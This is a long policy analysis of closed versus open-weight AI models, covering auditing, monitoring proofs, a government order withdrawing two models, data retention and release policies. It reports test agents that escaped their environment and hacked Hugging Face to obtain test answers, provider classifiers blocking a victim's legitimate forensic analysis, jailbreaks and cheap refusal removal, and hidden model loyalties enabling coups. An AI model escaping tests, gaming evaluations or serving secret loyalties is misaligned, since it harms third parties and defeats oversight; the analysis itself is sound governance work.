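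Providers could avoid most of the computation by proving only some answers. Suppose a provider signed every answer it sent, and customers later picked 300 at random and demanded proofs. The provider could not know in advance which answers would be checked. If 1% came from a substitute model, the customers would have a 95% chance of picking at least one, and the provider could not produce a valid proof for it. At FlashProve's speed, proving 300 requests of 1,024 tokens would take one H100 about 47 minutes. The check would work only if the proof covered the whole answer and the provider served the same version of the model that it proves.

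No closed provider offers this yet. Constantin quotes Anthropic's description of FlashProve as "intermediate progress", and the Ukrainian-language *Anthropic Is Working on a System to Confirm the Identity of AI Models* (Dmytro Syzov, 2026) reports no plans to deploy it at Anthropic or any other lab. Anthropic used software to check the mathematical protocol, but Pogorelec notes that the company does not promise that the paper, the checked protocol and the working code all match.

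Proofs also can't support a promise to delete data, because they can show that a calculation took place but not that nobody kept a copy of the request.

### Showing that a secret monitor ran

Providers have good reason to keep their monitors secret, because an attacker with a copy of a classifier could privately try thousands of wordings until one got through. Customers and governments therefore need a way to check that a monitor ran without learning how it works.

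With attestation, an outside reviewer could examine the server's software in confidence, confirm that every answer must pass through the monitor, and publish the software's measurement. Anyone could then verify that a server was running the reviewed software. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a related use of attestation, letting outsiders check which approved software assessed a grant application while the model stays private.

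A cryptographic proof could work for a text classifier because the classifier is also a neural network. The provider would commit to the classifier's weights and prove that the classifier had processed a given exchange. If the classifier normally added 1% to the cost of running the model and a proof cost 72 times as much as the calculation, proving every classifier run would add 72%. That is expensive, but far cheaper than proving the whole model's computation. Proving that a probe ran would be harder, because the provider would also have to prove that the activations came from the model while it processed that request.

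Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) observe that existing zero-knowledge proofs for language models cover only the model's own calculation, not the rest of the provider's pipeline. Song excludes external classifiers from the first version of *FlashProve-Next*, although a provider could commit to a classifier as a separate model.

The proof would also have to hide the monitor's verdict, because revealing that a conversation had triggered a silent alert would warn the person under investigation.

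Evidence that a monitor ran does not show that it works, since a classifier that approved everything could pass both kinds of check. An independent tester would have to test the exact version the provider had committed to and retest it after each update. Providers update monitors often because attackers change their methods, so a slow review could force a provider to choose between an outdated monitor and an unreviewed one. Neither kind of check can establish whether anyone at the company reads the alerts.

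### Human auditors and who pays them

An auditor inside the company can follow an alert from the classifier to the employee who handles it. The auditor can also interview staff, search storage systems for data the company said it had deleted, and compare the software on the servers with what the company told the public.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. The highest level requires continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. The levels matter for all three claims because a provider can change its model, monitors or storage rules the day after a short audit ends. Attestation could help audits reach the higher levels, since an auditor who had examined the software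 once could check automatically that the company was still running it.

Outside reviewers have so far seen much less than this. OpenAI restricted the researchers who investigated its Hugging Face incident. The British and American institutes tested closed models without the classifiers and could not see how well the monitors handled real customers. Pogorelec adds that outside evaluators cannot confirm that the model they tested is the one the provider serves to the public.

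According to noze, the proof a company can show an auditor in practice is its logs. Amazon Bedrock, which resells Claude and other models, does not log requests and answers unless the customer turns this on. Logs also come from the organisation under audit. An auditor can test them by sending requests from ordinary accounts and checking whether they appear, but it is much harder to detect other activity that the company never logged.

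A company that chooses and pays its auditor has some influence over the result, because it can hire someone else next time. *Frontier AI Auditing* discusses the risks of this "auditee pays" model and possible alternatives. The best evidence comes from an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 by Esther Duflo and colleagues. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In the experiment, some factories instead received randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central fund and whose work was sometimes rechecked by others. These auditors reported more honestly, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

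The pressure on auditors could be stronger in AI than it was in Gujarat. Only a few companies build frontier models, so an auditing firm that upset one of them could lose a large share of its business. Paying auditors from a common fund and assigning them at random would remove much of that pressure, but a company has little reason to join such a scheme voluntarily if it can choose a friendlier auditor.

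## Who gains power, and who becomes dependent, under each kind of release?

An audit can show that a provider keeps its promises, but even an honest provider has power over its customers. It can read what they write, refuse what they ask and stop serving them, and a government can order it to do any of these things. Open weights remove much of this control, though their users still depend on whoever trains the next model and whoever sells the hardware.

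### Two models switched off for everyone

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, it received a government order that led it to withdraw both, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg, which saw a copy of the letter, reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any "foreign person" access to either model, anywhere in the world. He also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to the same report, carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

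The order covered foreigners inside the United States who were not permanent residents, including those who worked at Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone that night, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

Lutnick did not explain the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) also cites David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, who said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model.

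Anthropic replied that every model it tried produced the same demonstration, including much weaker ones such as its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but Lutnick's letter contained no technical evidence to compare them with.

In an open letter dated June 14, more than 120 security and technology professionals asked the government to lift the order, as PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* reported. On June 26, Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 again. The permission also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's, according to Reddie (2026). The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, after about eighteen days. Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the time ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according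 to Fortune (2026).

Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its strongest new models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and advance copies of its threat reports. A dispute between one company and one government department therefore changed what customers in every country could do with the model.

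Rozenshtein writes that the government had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model before. It isn't clear that the law allows this. Export rules cover the "release" of technology, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a customer who sends a prompt never sees the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. It could reply that customers can copy a model's abilities through distillation, but under its own rules, a technology isn't released just because someone could access it. One company sued over the order on June 23. In July, a Commerce undersecretary told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order before it went out and that no such review was required (S&P Global, 2026).

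The order could take effect within hours because both models ran only on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights, it could not have complied. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest example of AI technology that export rules could cover, but Harvard Law Review notes an exception for software that has already spread widely. A government that wants to control an open-weight model therefore has to act before publication.

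Supporters of closed models can point to the same events, because if Sacks was right about the danger, the government needed a way to withdraw Fable 5 quickly, and it had one. But foreign customers also learned that they could lose a model overnight because of an American decision they had no part in. CEPA, a think tank that studies relations between Europe and the United States, argues that the shutdown hurt cyber defenders, angered Europeans and helped Chinese competitors. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

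### Conversations that courts can demand

Courts can obtain conversations that a provider keeps for safety reviews. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI over copyright and wanted the records as possible evidence that ChatGPT had reproduced their articles.

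The order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts, free and paid, and most API customers. It did not cover business customers with zero data retention contracts, since OpenAI had none of their records to preserve. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended in September 2025. The magistrate judge then ordered OpenAI to give the publishers' lawyers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that decision in January 2026.

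None of the people who wrote those conversations was a party to the lawsuit. Many had pressed "delete" and assumed the text would disappear within the 30 days OpenAI had promised. Removing names gives limited protection, because people describe their illnesses, employers and families in enough detail for an acquaintance to recognise them.

A business that runs a private copy of an open-weight model can also receive a court order for its records. But unlike a host's customers, it will know about the order, can contest it and has usually decided for itself how long to keep the records.

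Keeping records longer helps investigators catch campaigns that develop over weeks, as Anthropic argued when it introduced its 30-day rule, but it also leaves more for courts, thieves and curious employees to read. Systems that encrypt the records with the customer's own keys reduce this risk for large businesses, but people with personal accounts cannot yet choose them.

### A victim that the classifiers refused

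The provider also decides which requests count as misuse. Anthropic says it sets its hacking classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, because a wide safety margin catches more of the harmful ones. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Customers can complain or switch providers, but they have no part in deciding which requests are blocked.

The drawbacks became clear when AI agents broke into Hugging Face. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* dates the attack to the weekend of July 11, 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached some internal datasets and credentials, but that the company found no tampering with the public models.

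Hugging Face detected the break-in with the help of an AI system that reviews security alerts. To work out what the agents had done, its staff first sent a log of more than 17,000 events to leading closed models through their APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Using its own copy also let the company analyze the log without sending the stolen credentials in it to anyone else.

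At that point Hugging Face did not know who was behind the attack. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger internal prototype on a set of hacking problems. To measure the models' full ability, it had made them less likely to refuse and run them without the classifiers it uses for customers. The agents escaped the test environment, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them.

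OpenAI says its own security team also noticed the unusual activity. By the time the two companies were in contact, Hugging Face had started containing the attack and reconstructing it with open models. OpenAI later shut down the prototype and admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted security users.

Hugging Face's requests might have gone through if it had already belonged to such a programme, but a company under attack at the weekend can't wait for a provider to approve its application. Hugging Face advises defenders to test a capable model and have it ready on their own hardware before an attack. It also says that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. The company has a commercial interest in open models, although OpenAI's statement supports its account of using them.

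OpenAI could switch off the classifiers for its own test, but the victim, Hugging Face, could not get other providers to relax theirs for an investigation. A customer who attacked Hugging Face through an API would have faced monitoring designed to stop hacking, while OpenAI's own staff were subject only to the controls the company had chosen for internal work.

### Company leaders whom nobody outside monitors

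The same gap could matter much more if someone at a company, or in the government that controls it, wanted to use AI to take power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described this danger in an April 2025 report on AI-enabled coups. They were concerned with future systems that surpass the best human experts at skills such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking.

The argument starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out decisions and workers to keep the economy running, and any of these people may refuse. A leader who could replace enough of them with AI systems would no longer need their consent. If the systems obeyed that leader alone, strikes and civil disobedience would lose much of their force.

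The loyalty could also be secret. A chief executive might have AI researchers train the next model to serve the executive's interests while appearing to serve everyone's. That model could help build its successor and pass the loyalty on, until an army or a government was using a model with the same loyalty. Testers might not detect it, and the mathematical results on undetectable backdoors give some reason to take that possibility seriously.

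Even if the models have no hidden loyalties, a few people might keep the strongest ones for themselves. This could give them abilities in planning, hacking and weapons development that no court, newspaper or rival party could match. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. They think heads of state, military officials and company leaders could all attempt an AI-enabled coup, and that established democracies are not immune.

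Critics can reasonably object that much of this depends on abilities AI does not have and on armies handing over control they have good reason to keep. The gap in abilities is closing in at least one field, as Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. But hacking skill alone is not enough to govern a country, and a plot would also have to survive the suspicion of employees, soldiers and rival companies.

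Another objection is that developers could train models to refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order. That would help, but developers also make versions with fewer refusals for testing, as OpenAI did in July. An insider with access to such a version would not have to get around the public version's refusals. Developers could reduce this risk by making these versions only when a test requires them and deleting them afterwards.

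Oversight can also become a way to gain power. A president worried about disloyal AI companies might install allies to supervise them, and gain the control that the oversight was supposed to prevent. The Commerce order shows how much pressure a government can already apply. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes speculation that the government singled out Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply chain risk earlier in the year. Rozenshtein reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. Neither the speculation nor Hegseth's reaction proves a political motive, but Lutnick's letter set no standard that would have ruled one out.

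Publishing weights would be only a partial remedy. Open-weight models a few months behind the best closed ones limit how long a small group can hold abilities that nobody else has. But a company could publish one model while its leaders privately used a stronger one, and outsiders could inspect the published weights and still miss a secret loyalty. Plotters elsewhere could also use the published models. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar instead recommend audits for hidden loyalties, openness about what the strongest internal models can do, monitoring of how staff use them, and security against insiders. Unlike ordinary customer monitoring, these measures apply to the provider itself.

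### Who supplies the open models

People who choose open weights to avoid depending on a few American companies often end up with a Chinese model. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) examined about 1,500 leading open models and found that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then extended their lead. Several analyses of Hugging Face downloads put Chinese models ahead, though by different margins.

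| What the analysis counted | Chinese share | American share |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads, August 2024 to August 2025 (Stanford) | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| Downloads, February 2025 to February 2026 (Hugging Face) | 41% | 36.5% |
| Downloads of popular new models, 2025 (*Economies of Open Intelligence*) | 44.2% | 27.9% |

The Stanford figures come from The Decoder, which adds that the Chinese lead was much larger among derivatives, at 63%. daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* summarises Hugging Face's analysis, and The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* gives the figures for new models. The three studies covered different models and periods, so the table is not evidence that Chinese models' share more than doubled in a year.

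Downloads are also a poor measure of use. A host can download a model once and serve it to a million people, while an automated test may download the same small model every night. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that models with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% of all downloads to date, and that no model released in 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded by August. Most downloads therefore involve models far smaller and older than Kimi K3.

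Token counts are closer to actual use. In July, the five models with the most weekly traffic on OpenRouter were all Chinese and open-weight, made by Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). But TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026) put OpenRouter's share of the world's tokens at only 1% to 2% in February, and noted that it attracts people who favour open models. These figures show that Chinese companies lead among open models, but not that most AI use has moved to Chinese models. Mozilla's estimate that open models of all kinds handle about a fifth of usage suggests it has not.

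### What users of open weights still depend on

A downloaded model keeps working whatever its developer decides, but users depend on the developer for a better one. Meta kept the successor to its Llama models closed at first, and Alibaba restricts commercial use of its largest Qwen 3.8 model. The Chinese government could also order its companies to stop publishing models. Such an order would do less immediate damage than Lutnick's, because nobody would lose a model they already had. But a business that kept using its old copy would fall further behind each month, and would have to fix newly discovered faults itself or hire someone to do it.

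Low prices have increased this dependence. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, describes how cheap Chinese models attract users, whose modifications improve the models and attract more users. Alibaba's Qwen models alone had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face by March. Users have some protection if Alibaba raises its prices, because other hosts can keep offering the versions it has already published. If a closed provider raised its prices, its customers would have to pay more or switch models.

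Users of open models also depend on chipmakers. Most people reach the largest models through hosts that mainly use American chips. daily.dev notes that Nvidia dominates the hardware even though Chinese companies lead in open models. A European hospital that runs a Chinese model on its own machines may need Chinese developers for its next model and American permission to buy its next chips. It is still more independent than a customer of a closed provider.

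Derivatives can inherit the original model's faults. If one version of Qwen contained a backdoor or a tendency to write insecure code, thousands of products with different names might share it, and their makers might not know. Fine-tuning might remove the fault from some products but not others.

Repressive governments can use open models too. The surveillance system in Mali kept running on local models after Anthropic banned the consultant who built it. Open release matters most to repressive governments that could not train a strong model themselves. China can train its own, so it would have strong models even if its companies published none. Open models may also spread a government's influence among ordinary users, because a Chinese model can give censored or slanted answers even when it runs on a server in the user's own country.

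### The letter and the reply

More than 200 companies and other organisations, led by Nvidia, signed an open letter on July 24, 2026, while American officials were considering a ban on the use of Chinese open-weight models. The letter, posted on Microsoft's site as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to help startups and researchers get computing power.

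The signatories argue that open weights let businesses avoid dependence on one supplier, keep control of their data and pay for an expensive model only when a task needs one. They describe a handful of closed models as single points of failure that attackers can breach and that can go wrong in ways outsiders cannot detect. They also say defenders need models of similar strength to those attackers already use. They accept that nobody can recall published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace, but they do not think this justifies a ban.

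Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied a few days later in a statement on the company's site. Anthropic had not signed the letter, and Amodei wrote that the company had never asked for a ban on open-weight models. He called open models without dangerous abilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using open models would miss the real dangers, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to launch cyberattacks and an authoritarian government could train a dangerous model in secret without publishing it.

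Amodei proposed three other measures: keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, acting against industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from universities and startups, would be exempt. He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access and increase competition for at least some uses, but did not agree that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers.

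Both sides would profit from their own advice. Nvidia sells chips to companies that run models, so it gains customers when more companies run them. Hosts such as Together AI and Fireworks AI sell access to open models, and many other signatories buy AI and would like it to be cheaper. The signatories also include Hugging Face, Mozilla, CrowdStrike and Goodfire, all of which have supplied evidence about open models. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with cheap Chinese ones, so limits on chips and distillation would weaken its rivals. A testing requirement would also be easier to meet for a rich company that already tests its models. But commercial interest doesn't explain every signature, since OpenAI and Google also signed and earn most of their AI revenue from closed models.

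Fairly good evidence supports the claim about competition. Luong found that Chinese developers charge far less than their foreign competitors, and any company with the hardware can enter the market as a host. Axios reported that businesses were already moving routine work to cheaper models before Kimi K3 appeared. Competition is weaker in training new models, which only a few companies can afford at the largest scale.

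The Commerce order supports the warning about single points of failure, since one letter to one company removed a model from every country. Customers could still switch to another Anthropic model or another closed provider, so having several closed providers also gives some protection. An open-weight model is a different kind of backup, because a customer who has downloaded it can keep running it even if a provider goes out of business or loses its government's approval. This backup is useful even to a business that normally uses Claude, if the business has the hardware and has tested the model beforehand.

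Access to model weights has helped outside researchers develop safeguards, but those researchers can't make everyone who holds the weights use the safeguards.

### When wide access helps defenders

Wide access can help attackers and defenders at the same time, so the effect depends on timing. For a software flaw that both sides are looking for,

days of exposure = days until defenders install a repair − days until attackers have a working attack

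If the answer is negative, the repair arrives first and there is no exposure. The invented figures below illustrate why sensible people disagree.

| Who has a strong model | Repair installed after | Attack ready after | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70 days | 60 days | 10 days |
| Everyone, from the same day | 35 days | 5 days | 30 days |
| Only attackers | 70 days | 5 days | 65 days |
| Defenders, 30 days before attackers | 35 days | 35 days | None |

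Giving the model to everyone halves the time defenders need but triples the exposure, because defenders spend much of their time installing fixes rather than finding flaws. This supports Amodei's doubt that wide access must favour defenders. But if attackers already have a strong model, as in the situation the signatories describe, withholding it from defenders is even worse. Giving defenders a head start produces the best result.

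Hugging Face's experience fits the third row. The attacking agents had no classifiers to stop them, while the providers' safeguards kept the defenders from using the strongest models, so they turned to GLM-5.2. Lutnick's Commerce order also withdrew Mythos 5 from the security teams that Anthropic had chosen to receive it, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that this weakened allied countries' cyber capabilities. These cases show that restrictions can hurt defenders, but not that publishing every strong model would help them on balance, since nobody has counted the attacks that open models made possible.

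Biology is a harder case for the signatories. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while producing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. As an example, he cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid-19 vaccines into use. If the attack takes weeks and the defence takes years, speeding both up somewhat would still leave people exposed for a long time.

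Amodei would settle such questions by testing models before release. That is more careful than assuming an answer, but it may not be very different from a ban. A closed provider whose model fails a test can add classifiers, limit who may use it and try again. The developer of an open-weight model can retrain it or leave out dangerous knowledge, but if neither works, its only safe option is not to publish. The strictness of the test would therefore determine whether the most capable open models could be released. Anthropic also accepts that testing would have to be global, and include China, to be effective. Amodei thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons because they endanger China too.

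## Can monitoring and outside inspection be had together, and what do the rules require?

A provider can let selected outsiders inspect a closed model while still monitoring everyone else's use. A developer can also release weights only to some people, or to everyone after a delay. The table sorts these arrangements by who can monitor use, who can inspect the model and who decides on access.

| Arrangement | Who can monitor use | Who can inspect the model | Who decides on access |
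|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted auditors examine a closed model | The provider | The provider and the auditors | The provider, unless a law compels it |
| Legal protection for outside testers | The provider | Anyone with an account, but only through prompts | The provider, with limits on how it can punish testers |
| Download for approved recipients | Each recipient, on its own machines | Every recipient | The developer, until someone leaks a copy |
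| Closed weights in sealed hardware at the customer's site | The customer, and the provider if the machine reports to it | The provider | The provider, by contract |
| Publication after a delay | The developer at first, then only whoever runs a copy | Selected partners, then everyone | The developer, until publication |

Of these options, only vetted access lets outsiders study a model's internals while one company still monitors all use of the model. Its weakness, shown in the last column, is that the company being examined usually chooses its examiners.

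### Opening a closed model to outsiders

Companies and auditors have lacked a common way to describe how much access an audit had. In January 2026, Jacob Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. At the lowest level, evaluators get little information about the model and can only send it prompts. At the middle level, they get substantial information and some access beyond ordinary prompts. At the highest, they get comprehensive information and white-box access. The paper treats testing time separately, since a week with the weights may be less useful than two months with an API.

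The experiments described earlier suggest that the middle level would provide much of the benefit. The best tools in AuditBench only required being able to use the model outside the normal chat format, and Goyal and colleagues' lie detectors worked nearly as well with one layer of activations as with many. A provider could offer both kinds of access without handing over the weights.

Auditors can have full white-box access to a model without taking its weights away. They can send their analysis code to the provider's machines and receive only the results, or work in a secure room at the company. Either arrangement addresses the usual objection to full access, that every auditor who holds the weights is another target for thieves. But the provider can then see what the auditors are testing and could prepare for it. Running the tests in attested hardware would hide them from the provider, as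 long as the hardware is not compromised.

Researchers who test a model without the company's invitation risk losing their accounts or being sued, because finding flaws in safeguards often means breaking the provider's terms of use. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbour" in which companies would promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and disclose their findings responsibly. Companies would also promise not to close those researchers' accounts, with an independent body deciding who qualifies for this protection.

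American law only partly protects such researchers. Since 2022, the Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it may not cover someone who tests a model for political bias or knowledge of weapons rather than for security flaws.

European rules go further for companies that accept them. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, finished in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. Signatories promise to give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators for testing the models or publishing their findings, provided the evaluators don't disrupt the service, misuse customers' data or endanger the public. Anthropic,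 OpenAI and Google signed, but Meta refused.

The main argument against a safe harbour is that attackers could claim to be researchers, and monitoring could not distinguish them because both send the same prompts. Registering researchers in advance would help, as would requiring them to report flaws to the provider before publishing. Courts could enforce the promise not to sue fairly easily, since a researcher could cite it as a defence. The promise not to close researchers' accounts would be harder to enforce, because a provider could give another reason for closing one and only the provider has the records. A safe harbour would protect people who send prompts, but it would not let them read a closed model's activations.

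### Gated downloads and sealed machines

A developer that gives weights only to approved people has a list of recipients but cannot see what they do with the weights. Each additional recipient also makes a leak more likely. If each has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is about 2% with 20 recipients and 63% with 1,000. Meta released its first LLaMA model this way in February 2023, and someone posted the weights publicly within about a week.

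A developer can put a hidden mark in each copy to identify whoever leaks it. Tse and colleagues consider such marks useful for tracing a leaked model, but say that people can defeat them with some effort. Marks also can't recover leaked weights. Gated download is therefore better suited to a small group of laboratories than to a large group of customers, and to models whose leak would be embarrassing rather than dangerous.

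Sealed hardware is meant to let customers run a model on their own premises without access to its weights. Google announced in 2025 that organisations could run Gemini in their own data centres, offline if they wished, on Nvidia chips that keep the model and the customer's data encrypted during use. This gives a hospital or a defence ministry control of its records, and an order like the one that withdrew Fable 5 would not necessarily cut off a model on a machine that never connects to the provider. But the provider loses most of its ability to detect misuse unless the machine reports back, and the customer still can't inspect the model.

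The hardware is also harder to secure here than when a provider uses it to reassure customers, because the customer, who might want to break its protections, has constant physical access to the machine. Attacks such as TEE.fail need that access, and a customer who extracted the weights once could publish them permanently. Tse and colleagues describe a related idea for open weights, in which a model would run only after an authorised key unlocked it. They call it promising but note that nobody has demonstrated it on a frontier model.

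### GLM-5.3 and its two-week delay

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 after delaying them for safety reasons, as OpenAI had done with the much weaker GPT-2 in 2019. Z.ai announced the model on August 14, 2026, and said it would release the weights two weeks later, after testing and strengthening the safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, quoted in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay.

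Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities, but the model's ability to exploit them grew more than the company intended, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The model scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, although both use the same base model.

Accounts differ on how tightly Z.ai limited access in the meantime. Tse and colleagues, who include Z.ai staff, write that vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings and that broader access, including through the API, came later. eWeek reports that Z.ai reserved only the most sensitive exploit features for vetted partners. In both accounts, the public could not download the weights.

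Z.ai also used the announcement to help defenders by publishing a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, including parts of Linux. More than 1,000 were critical or high in severity, Axios reports. The company also offered to scan open-source maintainers' code with a GLM model on request.

The weights came out about two weeks after the announcement, under a licence that lets people run, modify and redistribute the model. Blanco describes one unusual condition, which is that a business offering others access to the model as a service must pass a Z.ai security review before using it commercially if the business and its affiliates took in more than $10 billion over twelve months. This covers the largest cloud companies, which already have security departments. Small hosts are exempt even if they do no monitoring, and so is anyone who runs a private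 copy.

The delay gave partners time to report a dangerous ability or a weak safeguard while Z.ai could still retrain the model or cancel the release. It also gave hosts time to prepare their own classifiers, and defenders with access time to look for flaws in their software before attackers had the same model.

The invented figures used earlier to illustrate exposure show roughly how much a head start of this length helps. In that example, defenders with a strong model needed 35 days to install a repair and attackers needed 5 days to build an attack, so simultaneous release left 30 days of exposure. If attackers get the model 14 days late, their attack is ready on day 19, and exposure falls to 16 days. This helps only organisations that had the model during those two weeks. A maintainer who first heard of a flaw from someone else's scan in September gained nothing. Google's Project Zero,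 a team that hunts for software flaws, normally gives companies 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details, so two weeks is short by industry standards.

The delay could not give Z.ai control over how people modified or used the model after publication, as the company acknowledged when it announced the model. Time spent strengthening refusals mostly benefited people on Z.ai's own service and users who never looked for an altered copy. Anthropic later removed the refusals for a few thousand dollars. That test was probably the most informative one for deciding whether to release the model, but it took place after the model had been published.

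Z.ai also set the length of the delay without waiting for the partners to finish their tests. Tests with a deadline can still stop a release, but the company had told customers and competitors to expect the weights, and its shares fell nearly 4% on the day of the announcement even with that promise. In a stronger version, the company would state in advance which results would postpone publication, and outsiders would try to remove the safeguards as part of the testing.

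Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows that delaying the release of a model's weights can be useful even when the delay has no safety purpose. Moonshot released the model on July 16, with the weights due by July 27, and UK AISI and CAISI published their joint hacking tests while the weights were still private. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts such temporary limits with those at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organisations must stay registered to use the models most capable of exploiting software.

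### Two policies for deciding what to publish

Concordia AI and Z.ai set out a general approach in November 2026, in the framework by Tse and colleagues. DeepSeek published its own policy on December 3. Both documents sort models into three groups.

| | Concordia AI and Z.ai | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | Green zone: the remaining risk is acceptable even if someone strips the safeguards | L1: weaker in the area than the strongest open-weight model, and passes the usual safety tests |
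| Publish with conditions | Yellow zone: the risk is tolerable only with further measures, such as a staged release, vetted access or an API while the review continues | L2: at least as strong as the best open-weight model but weaker than the leading closed ones; needs more analysis, mitigation and approval |
| Hold back by default | Red zone: the model crosses a "red line", an outcome defined in advance as unacceptable | L3: as strong as the leading closed models; publication needs documented evidence of a sufficient margin below the red lines |

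Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because safeguards and account checks stop some misuse of closed models. Suppose, hypothetically, that a closed model would succeed in 20% of dangerous attempts without these protections, and that the protections stop 95% of attempts. The model then succeeds in 1%. An open-weight model without lasting safeguards is equally dangerous by this measure if its unprotected success rate is only 1%. Any safeguard that works on a server but fails on a private copy makes the threshold lower for open-weight models than for closed ones.

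A second reason in the framework is that publishing a model gives it to everyone at once, from ordinary users who rely on known tricks to organisations with as much computing power as a developer. Developers should therefore test what the strongest of these could extract from the weights.

Whether an ability crosses the line also depends on how well society can cope with it. The same hacking skill might be tolerable in a country that patches its software quickly and intolerable in one that doesn't. Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgement rather than a separate threshold for each factor. This is sensible, but two honest developers could put the same model in different zones, and a developer eager to publish could nearly always find a reason to choose yellow. The framework presents GLM-5.3, a model made by one of the framework's two sponsors, as an example of good practice.

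DeepSeek's rule is more mechanical. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that the company classifies each model separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, regardless of the model's overall ranking. DeepSeek also assesses the downloadable weights separately from its website and API.

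*DeepSeek Sets a "Threshold" for Open Source* (Zhao, 2026, in Chinese) reports that for each area, the evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the measures available on that channel reduce the risk enough. A model that DeepSeek plans to publish must be tested again with the service's filters switched off. The question about inclination matters most for loss of control, which DeepSeek defines to include a model copying itself, deceiving people or resisting changes to its goals. A model's reluctance is less reassuring for hacking, because a user can retrain the model to be willing.

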